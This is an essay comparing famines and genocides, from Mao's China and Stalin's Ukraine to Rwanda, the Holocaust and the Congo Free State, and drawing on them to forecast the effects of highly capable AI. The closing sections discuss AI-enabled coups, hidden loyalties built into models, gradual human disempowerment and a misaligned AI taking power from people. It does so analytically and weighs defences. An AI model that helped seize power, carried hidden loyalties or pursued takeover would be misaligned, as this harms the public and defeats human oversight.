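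Mao knew by late 1958 that the Great Leap Forward was killing people. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) describes how he condemned officials for working peasants to exhaustion without enough food, and recognised that a major reason was the officials' fear of being labelled rightists. But in March 1959, when grain collection fell short, he called for a relentless effort to collect more and said peasants would not rebel if the state took no more than a third of the harvest. He also said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars think he meant it, but Bernstein thinks he was exaggerating, since shortly afterwards he was worrying about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. Some of his subordinates may have taken him literally.

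The best chance to change course came in July 1959, at a party meeting in Lushan, where the defence minister Peng Dehuai criticised the Great Leap. Time's *No Dissent*, a participant's account, describes the hope that the party would correct its policies. Instead Mao removed Peng and began a second, harsher campaign against rightists. The party later admitted that it had wrongly labelled 70% of the 3.65 million officials it accused in 1959–60.

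China's 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller per person than the year before, yet the state took 39.7% of it and kept 28% after sending some back to the countryside. Officials who could not fill their quotas accused peasants of hiding grain, then searched their homes and beat them. Local leaders also intercepted letters to the central government. One county party secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to withhold 100 of them. A man who had written to Mao about mass starvation was sentenced to hard labour.

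Deaths peaked in early 1960. The government began to respond systematically that summer, and in October Mao received a report that hunger and violence had killed 1.05 million people in Xinyang, a single prefecture in Henan. In 1961 the state finally sent large amounts of grain to the villages, using up 30 million tons of reserves.

Those reserves could have fed about 158 million people for a year at 1,871 calories a day, a generous allowance for a population that includes children. Most of the victims were also still alive when Peng spoke. In He and Wu's data, the average county had 18 deaths per 1,000 people in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961, compared with 10 to 13 in normal years. On those figures, about 60% of the extra deaths came in 1960.

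### Rigid quotas and frightened officials

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that the countryside as a whole kept enough food for its people to survive. They estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, rural people had an average of 2,329 calories a day and needed about 804 to stay alive. So the famine must have depended on which villages had the food.

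The researchers blame the way the state set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota before the harvest, using production figures that were often two or more years old, and did not adjust it when crops failed. They also took a larger share from more productive regions. In the researchers' example, two farming regions and a city need 100 tons of food each, and the government expects one year in five to be bad.

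| Tons of grain | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Average harvest the government expects | 240 | 163 |
| Fixed quota | 106 | 29 |
| Harvest in a bad year (20% lower) | 200 | 136 |
| Left in the region in a bad year | 94 | 107 |

Region A grows more grain in the bad year but goes hungry, while Region B has some to spare. Together they keep 201 tons and need 200, so sharing the grain would prevent the famine.

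Across 19 provinces, too, more people died during the famine in those that produced more food per person, which was not true in other years. Differences in how zealously provinces carried out the Great Leap explained much less. Because officials had falsified many statistics, Meng and colleagues also estimated the productivity of 511 counties from weather and soil, and used the 1990 census to see how many people born around the famine years had survived. They found a similar pattern. By their rough calculation, rigid quotas account for 32–43% of famine deaths.

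The claim that there was enough food overall is less secure. People doing heavy farm work would probably not survive for long on 804 calories a day. He and Wu also find much less grain left in the villages. In their data, the average county kept less than 165 kilograms per person per year during the famine, or about 1,620 calories a day. If they are right, there was little spare food, and rigid quotas made a general shortage much deadlier in some places.

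He and Wu studied the fear that made officials lie. They compared how many people the party had purged in 1,389 counties in 1957–58 with what happened in those counties during the Great Leap. Where the party had purged more people, officials exaggerated harvests more and took too much grain more often, and more people died. The predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per 1,000 in a county with 226 purge victims, compared with 26 per 1,000 in one with 55.

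To check that the purge was the cause, the researchers used the dates on which Communist armies had taken each county in the civil war. Counties taken just after a cut-off date had more purge victims, and later more famine deaths, than those taken just before it. The effect is modest, but the method measures only differences between counties. If the purge also frightened officials in counties with few victims, its total effect was larger.

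A better-known study of officials' motives, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011), compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. It reported that alternates took about 3% more excess grain, that this was associated with 1.11 more deaths per 1,000 people, and that rank explained 16.83% of the excess death rate. But in a 2023 notice, the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that errors may make the study's core findings unreliable, and the original data are no longer available.

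Kung returned to the question with a different design in *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), comparing leaders ranked just above and just below the line between full and alternate membership. The gap in grain collection between these leaders was three times as large as the average gap between full and alternate members. Ambition is a plausible motive, but we should not rely on the figure of 16.83%.

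### Did Beijing choose to let people starve?

Mass killing has to be deliberate, so whether the Great Leap famine counts depends on what the leaders knew. In *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda (2011) argues that the leaders discovered the scale of the disaster late, partly because China had no secret police as well informed as the Soviet one. He calls their conduct reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance, which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions. Bernstein, who is harsher, thinks Mao had learned in 1958 how much harm such policies did and wilfully ignored it when he revived them after Lushan.

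These views are closer than they look, because both men think Mao lacked good information in 1960. Mao himself was the main reason, since he had punished the people who might have supplied it. His policies killed farmers whether or not he intended their deaths.

Local leaders also had some choice. In 1960 the death rate was 68.6 per 1,000 in Anhui and 54 in Sichuan, but only 12.3 in Shaanxi. In *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962*, Bramall (2011) finds that zeal at the top contributed heavily to deaths in Sichuan, but rejects the view that the blame lies squarely with Mao and the party leadership.

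Ó Gráda also disputes the highest estimate of the death toll. The historian Frank Dikötter reached 45 million by raising another scholar's estimate by about half, and assumed that only 10 people per 1,000 would have died each year in normal times. Ó Gráda thinks that rate is implausibly low for so poor a country. In a population of about 650 million, assuming a normal rate of 15 per 1,000 instead would lower the estimate by almost 10 million deaths over three years.

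The famine also shows that a ruler's self-interest, on which Olson's argument relies, can protect people only if he knows when he is taking too much. For more than a year, almost everyone who reported to Mao had a reason to say that all was well.

### Why India had no famine on this scale

India, another huge, poor farming country, has had no comparable famine since independence in 1947. Its last one, in Bengal in 1943, killed two to three million people under British rule. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press.

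Sen gives two reasons. Newspapers and opposition parties tell a government about hunger that its own officials might hide, and voters punish a government that does nothing. He acknowledges on OUPblog that votes alone can't explain it, because a famine usually threatens less than 10% of the population. Everyone else has to hear about the victims and care enough to make the government act, so he considers public argument very important.

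The Chinese record fits the first reason very well. If a newspaper had been free to print one of those 100 letters from Guizhou, Mao might have learned of the famine months before he did from the Xinyang report.

But India differed from China in other ways. Ó Gráda cites one set of estimates in which India's income per person in 1957 was about 54% higher than China's. Indian farmers could also sell grain, store it and leave home to look for work. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of the twentieth century's famine deaths happened in economies without markets, so central planning may deserve some of the blame that Sen gives to dictatorship. The effects of central planning and dictatorship are hard to separate, because a government that answers to voters would struggle to seize every farmer's grain.

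Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenges Sen's rule with the drought of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar. The state government did not declare a famine until April 1967, after an election had brought a new coalition to power. Even so, the official count of starvation deaths was in the low thousands, partly because of large shipments of American wheat. Whether Bihar refutes the rule depends on what Sen means by "substantial", and the vagueness of that word makes the rule harder to refute than it should be.

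Sen has never claimed that democracy ends ordinary hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze estimated that India's normal death rate, which was higher than China's, caused as many extra deaths every eight years as the whole Chinese famine. Journalists report sudden famines but rarely report a child's death from chronic malnutrition. India's elections also came too late to help the people, at least hundreds of thousands, who died in religious massacres when Britain divided the country in 1947.

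### Were Ukrainians targeted in 1932 and 1933?

About one in eight people in Soviet Ukraine, or 3.9 million of 31 million, died in the famine of the early 1930s, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Holodomor and Mao's Famine* (2017), a blog essay based on histories of both famines. As in China, the government had forced farmers into collectives and took grain they needed to live.

Joseph Stalin had better information than Mao. In August 1932 he wrote to a colleague that the party might lose Ukraine. That autumn the government cut off manufactured goods to villages that missed their grain quotas, and in January 1933 it stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. The January order is hard to attribute to ignorance, because officials issued it in response to people fleeing hunger.

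Statistical evidence suggests that government policy made ethnic Ukrainians more likely to die in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. In *The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* (2021), Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian compared provinces and districts across Russia, Ukraine and Belarus and found that more people died where Ukrainians made up a larger share of the population, even outside Ukraine. The state also took more grain from those areas than their harvests could explain. The researchers roughly estimate that bias against Ukrainians explains up to 92% of famine deaths in Ukraine.

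Naumenko's own *The Political Economy of Famine* (2021) attributes up to 52% of the deaths to collective farming and at most about 8% to the weather. The 92% and the 52% add up to more than the total, so they can't be shares from separate causes, but they can overlap if officials imposed collective farming more harshly on Ukrainians.

This is good evidence of discrimination, but it doesn't show whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a people or to crush a region he thought disloyal. An even larger share of Kazakhs died, more than a third, after the state seized their herds and tried to force them to settle.

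### The Holocaust and the destruction of states

Germany's murder of nearly six million Jews is the best-known example of a modern state using its full capacity to kill. Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) describes it as an administrative process in which officials defined who was Jewish, seized Jews' property, gathered them together and killed them.

Timothy Snyder's *Black Earth* (2015) argues that Jews were most likely to die where Germany or the Soviet Union had destroyed the state. Jews there lost their citizenship, and no government remained for Germany to bargain with. Local people who had worked for the Soviet occupiers could also prove their loyalty to the Germans by helping to kill Jews.

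Snyder compares Estonia with Denmark, two small countries with few Jews. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940 and deported or shot many of its leaders. When Germany invaded a year later, about three-quarters of Estonia's roughly 4,400 Jews escaped or had already been deported to the Soviet interior. The Germans and their Estonian helpers killed almost all of the thousand who stayed. In Denmark, the German occupiers left the king, parliament and police in place until August 1943. When they tried to seize the Jews that October, Danes ferried about 7,200 of them to Sweden. The Germans caught fewer than 500, and more than 98% of Denmark's Jews survived.

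Denmark and Estonia are a poor comparison, though. Sweden was a few kilometres from Denmark and willing to take refugees. The Germans also moved against the Jews in Denmark two years later than in Estonia, when they were losing the war and still wanted Danish food and cooperation.

Bulgaria is a better test, because the same government treated two groups of Jews differently. It refused to hand over the roughly 48,000 who lived within its pre-war borders and were its citizens. But in the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia it occupied, where Jews had lost the protection of their own states, its officials rounded up more than 11,000 for the Germans, who murdered nearly all of them. Romania similarly killed huge numbers of Jews in territory it took from the Soviet Union, while most of those in its central regions survived.

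Historians who instead stress German bureaucracy and antisemitism have strong evidence. Hungary still had a government, police and civil service after Germany occupied it in March 1944, and they helped deport about 437,000 Jews in eight weeks. Hungary's head of state stopped the deportations in July, before they reached most of the Jews in Budapest, but he could have done so earlier. In the Netherlands, the queen and ministers had fled but the civil service kept working, and its excellent population records helped the Germans find Jews. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews died.

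Violence also depended on local society. *A Source of Escalation or a Source of Restraint?* (Chenoweth and Perkoski, 2020) cites work by the sociologist Helen Fein showing that violence against Jews was lower where churches actively opposed antisemitism and deportation. In eastern Poland, the Soviet retreat in 1941 left every town without a state, yet Jeffrey Kopstein and Jason Wittenberg found pogroms in fewer than one in ten of the places where Jews and non-Jews lived together. Pogroms were more likely where Jews had been organising politically for equal rights.

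Snyder's argument is most convincing on why Jews' chances of survival varied so much from place to place, but it doesn't explain why Germany wanted to kill Jews at all. The argument also helps make sense of Uzonyi's cross-country finding that genocide is less likely after a state collapses. Estonia's own state, which might have protected Jews, had collapsed while Germany's was still working very well.

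### Rwanda's local administration

In 1994, Rwanda was one of the poorest countries in the world, yet its government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people in about a hundred days. Most of the dead were Tutsi, a minority whom the country's Hutu leaders had long treated as outsiders. Tutsi-led rebels had invaded in 1990, and the killing began in April 1994 after unknown attackers shot down the president's plane.

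The Rwandan state was poor, but it reached almost every household. Prefectures were divided into about 145 communes, and communes into sectors and cells. The president appointed each commune's mayor. Every adult carried an identity card stating whether they were Hutu or Tutsi, and officials regularly summoned people for compulsory community work. Alison Des Forges's *Leave None to Tell the Story* (1999) documents how officials used these routines for murder. They called men out to search for Tutsi, posted them at roadblocks to check cards, and often described the killing as work.

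Events in the southern prefecture of Butare show how much depended on particular officials. Its prefect, the only Tutsi prefect in the country, kept the area fairly calm for nearly two weeks. The government then dismissed him, and on 19 April the interim president came to Butare and urged people to join the killing. Large massacres followed within days. In the commune of Giti, the mayor arrested people who attacked Tutsi, and no genocide took place there. But rebel troops reached Giti early, so we don't know how long he could have held out.

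Leader Maynard finds that in most mass killings over the past century, few of the killers acted only because someone threatened to kill them, and that even the most powerful regimes needed a good deal of willing help. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted killers in Rwanda, and many described pressure from other Hutu and fear of the rebels. Leaders had told them that their Tutsi neighbours were part of the enemy army. Leader Maynard thinks mass killing usually depends on such claims, in which leaders use familiar ideas about security to present civilians as a deadly threat.

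Strong community ties didn't reliably protect people either. Chenoweth and Perkoski describe research showing that some Rwandan churches slowed the violence, while others helped to organise it. They also compared mass killings by states and found that those in countries with active, independent civic groups tended to be shorter but deadlier, especially where inequality was high. They looked only at killings that had already begun, so civic groups might still be good at preventing killings from starting.

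### Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal

In *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), Straus compared Rwanda and Sudan with three African countries that had armed conflicts along ethnic or regional lines but no genocide.

Côte d'Ivoire came closest to genocide. From the 1990s, some of its politicians promoted *ivoirité*, the idea that northerners and the children of immigrants were not true Ivorians. Rebels seized the north in 2002, militias attacked northerners in the south, and about 3,000 people died after a disputed election in 2010. In Mali, the army massacred Tuareg and Arab civilians during a rebellion in the early 1990s, but the government then negotiated peace. Senegal has fought separatists in its Casamance region since 1982, and its soldiers have tortured and killed civilians there, but never on a scale close to genocide.

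Straus's main explanation is the story each country's early leaders told about who the nation belonged to. Rwanda's first presidents said it belonged to the Hutu majority. Félix Houphouët-Boigny in Côte d'Ivoire and Léopold Senghor in Senegal described nations made up of many peoples, and Mali's leaders did much the same. When war came to these three countries, politicians who wanted to treat a whole group as the enemy had to argue against an idea most people had grown up with.

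Other things held leaders back. Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa farms depended on northern and immigrant workers, so driving them out would have ruined the economy. French and United Nations troops stood between the two sides. Straus uses the word "restraint" for anything that leads people to hold back from large-scale violence.

These comparisons are more informative than a list of genocides, because all of the countries had war and ethnic division. But the threats to their governments weren't equal. Rwanda's rebels were fighting their way to the capital and soon took power, whereas the Casamance separatists never came close to overthrowing Senegal's government. A tolerant founding story is also easy to find in a country that avoided genocide. Côte d'Ivoire had both a tolerant story and an intolerant one, and someone writing after a genocide there would have quoted the intolerant one.

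### The Congo Free State

King Leopold II needed the agreement of ministers and an elected parliament to govern Belgium, but he ruled the Congo Free State by decree from 1885 to 1908 and never visited it.

From the early 1890s, King Leopold II's government in the Congo Free State claimed most of the land and its wild rubber. Its agents and the companies it licensed set quotas for villages and often earned more when they collected more rubber. Armed guards held women hostage until the men returned with enough rubber, and soldiers burned villages that refused. Officers who suspected their men of wasting bullets made them bring back a severed hand for each cartridge, and soldiers sometimes cut hands from living people to meet the count.

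Nobody knows how many died, because there was no proper census until the 1920s. Estimates of the fall in population run from about one million to more than ten million. Much of the fall came from disease, hunger, flight and lower birth rates, which makes the figure one of the most disputed in any global total.

Leopold depended on Congolese labour, but this gave him little reason to protect the workers. He didn't need any particular village to survive, because his agents could move on to another, and he expected cheaper rubber from Asian plantations to end the boom within years. In Olson's theory, a ruler in these conditions behaves like a roving bandit.

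The Congolese resisted, sometimes for years, but they had no vote or court that could stop King Leopold II. Pressure from abroad did stop him. Missionaries published photographs, the shipping clerk Edmund Morel noticed that ships brought rubber back from the Congo but took mainly guns and ammunition there, and the British consul Roger Casement confirmed the abuses in a 1904 report. Belgium's parliament took over the colony in 1908. The worst violence declined, although forced labour continued for decades.

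The same man was therefore a fairly harmless king in one country and a catastrophic ruler in the other. An obvious explanation is that his power was limited only in the first, though racism and distance also made it easier for Belgians to ignore what he was doing in the second.

### Comparing the cases

The table rates each case on seven conditions. The ratings are judgements made with knowledge of the outcome, and there are too few cases to work out how much each condition contributed. India's row concerns famine, while the other rows concern killing, famine or both.

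Leaders held unchecked power in all of these disasters, but Côte d'Ivoire also had weak limits on its president and avoided genocide. Rulers in China, Ukraine and the Congo depended on the people who became their victims, but that did not protect them. State capacity had no consistent effect, because outcomes depended on who controlled the state and what they wanted to do with it.

| Case | State capacity | Executive constraints | Flow of information | Dependence on the victims | War or threat | Exclusionary ideology | Chance of exit |
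|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | Strong at taking grain, weak at measuring harvests | Almost none | Blocked by fear | High | No major war; leaders feared "rightists" | Against class enemies | Very low |
| Soviet Ukraine, 1932–33 | High | Almost none | Reached Stalin, hidden from the public | High | Stalin feared losing Ukraine | Against richer peasants and Ukrainian nationalists | Very low from January 1933 |
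| India after 1947 (no comparable famine) | Moderate | Elections, courts and parliament | Fairly free press | Moderate | Several wars | Not official policy | High |
| Estonia, 1941 | Own state destroyed; German state strong | None on the occupiers | Controlled by the occupiers | Very low | World war | Extreme among the occupiers | High before the Germans came, then almost none |
| Denmark, 1943 (most Jews survived) | Own administration still working | Some, because Germany wanted cooperation | Warning reached the Jews in time | Low, but Germany needed other Danes | World war | Extreme among the occupiers | High, by boat to Sweden |
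| Rwanda, 1994 | Poor, but reached every village | Very weak | Radio spread propaganda | Low | Civil war, with rebels advancing | Strong | Low because of roadblocks |
| Côte d'Ivoire, 2002–11 (no genocide) | Moderate, but lost the north | Weak at home; foreign troops present | Mixed | High | Civil war | Present but contested | Moderate |
| Mali, 1990s (no genocide) | Low | Stronger after elections in 1992 | Fairly free after 1991 | Low | Regional rebellion | Weak | Moderate, across borders |
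| Senegal since 1982 (no genocide) | Moderate | Moderate | Fairly free | Low | Regional rebellion | Weak | Moderate |
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Low, but far better armed than the villages | None in the Congo | Hidden until campaigners exposed it | High for labour, low for any one village | Local revolts | Colonial racism | Some, into the forest or across borders |

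## Using the historical record to forecast the effects of highly capable AI

People who forecast the effects of AI often argue from history, but they use different parts of it. Some expect AI to add to the power of existing states, much as railways and telegraphs did. Others fear that it will let a few people rule without anyone else's cooperation, or that AI systems will become the ruling power themselves.

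### Three analogies and the evidence for each

If AI mainly strengthens existing states, there is plenty of relevant evidence. Colaresi and Carey's results, and Chae's on civil wars, suggest that stronger forces endanger people under unconstrained rulers but can protect them under constrained ones. The same AI system could therefore make people safer in one country and less safe in another. States would also use their new power in wars with each other, and there is no apparent limit on how deadly those wars can become.

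We know much less about rule without cooperation, because nobody has ever managed it. King Leopold II came fairly close in the Congo, where he answered to no local voters or courts. But he still needed thousands of African soldiers, who mutinied in 1895 and 1897. Governments funded by oil are another partial example, since they need few taxpayers.

There is no direct evidence about how people would fare under the rule of AI systems, so forecasters reason by analogy from conquests of weaker societies or from the way humans treat other species.

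Rulers can also be overthrown by the forces they rely on. Medieval Egypt's sultans bought enslaved boys from abroad and trained them as soldiers, partly because men with no local ties seemed more likely to be loyal. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and took power, and they ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. Someone who used AI to seize power would run a similar risk of losing it to the AI systems, because he would have to trust them and would have few people left to keep them in check.

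### Seizing power with AI

Anyone who tries to take over a country normally needs many others to help or at least stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

People who worry about AI-enabled coups think AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that an army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

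Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, each with a 90% chance of going along, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 20 agree is

0.9^20 ≈ 12%

Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each independently has a 90% chance of going along. The chance that all of them do is 0.9^20 ≈ 12%. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the officers, the plot needs only five people, and its chance rises to 0.9^5 ≈ 59%. Real officers watch each other before choosing a side, so these numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect.

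AI systems could also refuse. If copies of a single model fill the 15 posts and that model has a 50% chance of refusing, the plot's chance of success falls to about 30%. But one decision then replaces the separate decisions of 15 people, and whoever trains the model largely controls that decision. Proposed defences therefore include training AI systems not to help with coups, letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones.

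### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that governments and economies serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't work without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may matter more, although we hardly notice it because it has always been true.

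States have needed educated workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow Tilly in arguing that this need pushed rulers towards public schooling and political rights, and they add that it helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies. In oil states, where the need is weaker, governments tax people less, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

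AI could weaken this dependence everywhere. If AI does most of the work, most tax revenue will come from AI companies' profits. If it does the policing and fighting, a government will no longer have to worry that its forces might refuse an order or let protesters overthrow it. Competition makes this hard to resist, because a country that keeps people in these jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend money lobbying against limits. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

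They distinguish a mild outcome from a severe one. In the mild one, people may be rich and safe, with less crime and corruption than now, but have little say in what happens. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities, and the process could end in human extinction.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. This assumption weakens any forecast of where the process ends. It matters less for the early stages, since a government could stop depending on its soldiers long before AI reached its full potential.

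### Small groups that conquered large ones

Another pessimistic argument relies on cases in which small groups overpowered much larger populations. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in 1521 after landing with only several hundred Spaniards, and Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca emperor with fewer than 200. Portugal, a small and fairly poor kingdom, used better ships and cannon to control trade along coasts whose peoples far outnumbered its own. The English East India Company began as a trading firm but later raised its own army and taxed much of India. Each had only a modest advantage in weapons, organisation or planning. A superintelligence (an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work) would have a much larger one, so it might not need many resources to begin with.

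According to this argument, control over resources and institutions helps with almost any goal, so an AI could end up taking power from people even if its goal were harmless and it hated no one.

These examples show that such conquests are possible, but not how likely they are, because they include only the successes. Other attempts failed. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 400 men, and only four of those who marched inland reached Mexico. In 1896, Ethiopia defeated a better-armed Italian army. The successful conquerors also had help that an AI might lack. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fought for Cortés, and smallpox killed many of the defenders.

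A believer in the argument can reply that an AI could find human allies too, perhaps more easily than Cortés did, since it could talk to millions of people at once. That seems right, but a takeover would then depend at first on human cooperation, which people could withhold.

What conquerors wanted also affected how they treated the people they defeated. In India, the British wanted taxes from farmers, so they needed the farmers. In much of Australia, settlers wanted the land and often had little use for the people already living on it. India still suffered enormous famines under British rule, so being useful to the conquerors was a poor guarantee of safety. An AI that needed land and energy but no human labour would have even less reason than the settlers to keep people alive.

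### Did rulers' need for people protect them?

All these arguments share the premise that every ruler until now has needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who could refuse to cooperate. The premise is true, but this dependence protected people less than the arguments imply.

Chinese farmers starved under Mao and Ukrainians starved under Stalin, even though both rulers depended on them. Rwanda's government needed huge numbers of ordinary people to help with the killing, and huge numbers did. Refusal did save lives in Butare and Budapest. But Rwanda's government soon dismissed the prefect who had held off the massacres in Butare, and Hungary's head of state stopped the deportations only after more than 400,000 people had been taken.

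Rulers' dependence on their people probably does more to limit the size of a disaster than to prevent one. A ruler who kills most of his farmers and soldiers soon has no food and no army, and China's leaders did eventually send grain back to the villages. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that past regimes collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI removed that limit, atrocities might not become much more frequent, but the worst ones could be far larger.

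In Olson's terms, a subject who pays no tax is worth nothing to a ruler who cares only about revenue. But he also gains nothing by killing people who neither threaten him nor own anything he wants. Automation makes people easier to sacrifice but doesn't give a ruler a motive to kill them, so anyone forecasting violence also has to explain where the motive would come from.

### AI as an enforcer of peace

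AI policing could reduce both murder and the harshness of punishment by catching more attackers. In the Pacifist's Dilemma, a ruler who catches one attacker in ten needs a penalty of about 500 to make peace the better choice in every case. If AI surveillance let him catch nine in ten, a penalty of about 56 would be enough. Better detection might also have made El Salvador's mass arrests less indiscriminate, but only if the government had wanted to distinguish gang members from their neighbours.

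Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have much less crime. Their objection is close to Locke's: the system that prevents crime could also prevent every effective protest, so nothing would restrain whoever controls it. A defender could answer that courts and legislatures might also use AI to examine what the government does. That would preserve the balance Acemoglu and Robinson describe only if these bodies had systems as good as the government's and could still make the government obey them.

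The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for more enforcement in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, the balls drawn have all been beneficial, mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one from glass, metal and a battery. Cities could not have survived, because any large population includes a few people who want to kill as many others as possible.

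Bostrom argues that a world facing such a technology would probably need policing good enough to stop almost anyone from using it, and global governance strong enough to stop states from using it against each other. This extends Hobbes's argument from neighbours to the whole planet. He doesn't claim that the case for building these institutions now outweighs the case against, and he accepts that they could help a tyrant stay in power.

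In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) thinks humanity will probably discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions, cheap to follow, that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He also expects superintelligent AI to speed up their discovery. But he argues that the main danger is the power such an AI confers, whether a person directs it or it directs itself, because a perfectly obedient system could do enormous damage for a murderous ruler. This also applies to a world government.

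To meet the break-even condition, a defender of world government would have to prove that it would prevent at least as many expected deaths as it caused. Suppose that without one, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year of a disaster that kills 15% of humanity. The expected toll is 15,000/500 = 30 deaths per 100,000 people per year. If a world government removed this risk completely but had a 1 in 300 chance each year of killing 15% of humanity itself, the expected toll would be 15,000/300 = 50, so it would kill more people than it saved. We can't estimate either probability from history, but the historical record does suggest that having nowhere to flee would be a serious loss. Denmark's Jews survived because they could reach Sweden, and under a world government there would be no other country to escape to.

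### Why a misaligned AI might leave people alone

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want. Some optimists accept that such a system could become far more powerful than humanity, but doubt that it would harm us. They point out that when powerful creatures have different goals, they usually cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Humans protect bees because bees pollinate crops. We could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. We give almost no thought to plankton.

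Greater ability makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid or trade with one. So we can't predict from an AI's ability alone which it would choose. If it wanted more energy, for example, it might find a new source instead of fighting over ours.

This is a good reply to anyone who argues directly from power to extinction. But counting relationships between species is falsely reassuring, because most species hardly meet. The relevant cases are those where the stronger party wanted something the weaker one was using. Humans have driven many forest species extinct without hostility, by clearing land for farms.

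Optimists also note that weak groups can inflict heavy losses on strong ones. Guerrillas have often done so, but this becomes less reassuring as the gap in ability grows. The argument from cooperation weakens in the same way. People protect bees because replacing them would be expensive, and an AI that could do all human work cheaply would have no such reason to protect us. The optimistic case therefore depends partly on people remaining useful.

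### Do governments still need people in late 2026?

Those in power still need people as workers. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed American adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their jobs in May 2026, but for only 6.3% of all working hours. It saved about 2.2% of all working hours, or roughly one in 45.

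Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 9% of American workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for over half of all the hours saved, while 55% don't use AI regularly. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, report that in most occupations and tasks where people use generative AI, fewer than half of workers use it.

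There was also little sign early in the year that AI had affected employment. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten said AI had not changed employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to cut jobs by an average of only 0.7% over the next three.

But AI is improving fast. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects, such as designing a building or a game, that AI systems complete at least as well as a paid professional, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. Another increase by the same factor would take it to about 100%, though the remaining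 projects are presumably harder. American companies blamed AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in the first half of 2026, equal to well under 0.1% of the country's workers.

The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's tasks, and they scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, in which none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. Governments could not yet replace most of their taxpayers with AI, but we shouldn't count on this lasting for decades.

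A ruler could stop needing soldiers well before he stops needing taxpayers. The United States is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A Pentagon memo of 30 November called for a nominee for commander by 7 January and set a target of initial operation by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

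Congress must authorise the new command, so a legislature still has a say. But according to the memo, if Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". It is too early to know how much of the plan could go ahead that way.

The command's existence doesn't show that soldiers have lost the power to refuse, because a drone without a pilot on board may still have a remote pilot, along with mechanics, analysts and an officer who approves the strike. The argument depends on how many people an attack requires and whether any of them can stop it, so a force of 10,000 drones with 10,000 operators is quite different from the same force with ten.

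International rules could require human control, but binding rules are not close. Before United Nations talks in Geneva in November, seven countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. At the talks, scores of countries instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). Any one country can block an agreement because the talks work by consensus. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread.

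Even a binding agreement might not cover a government's use of drones against peaceful protesters, because the talks took place under a treaty that covers weapons in armed conflict.

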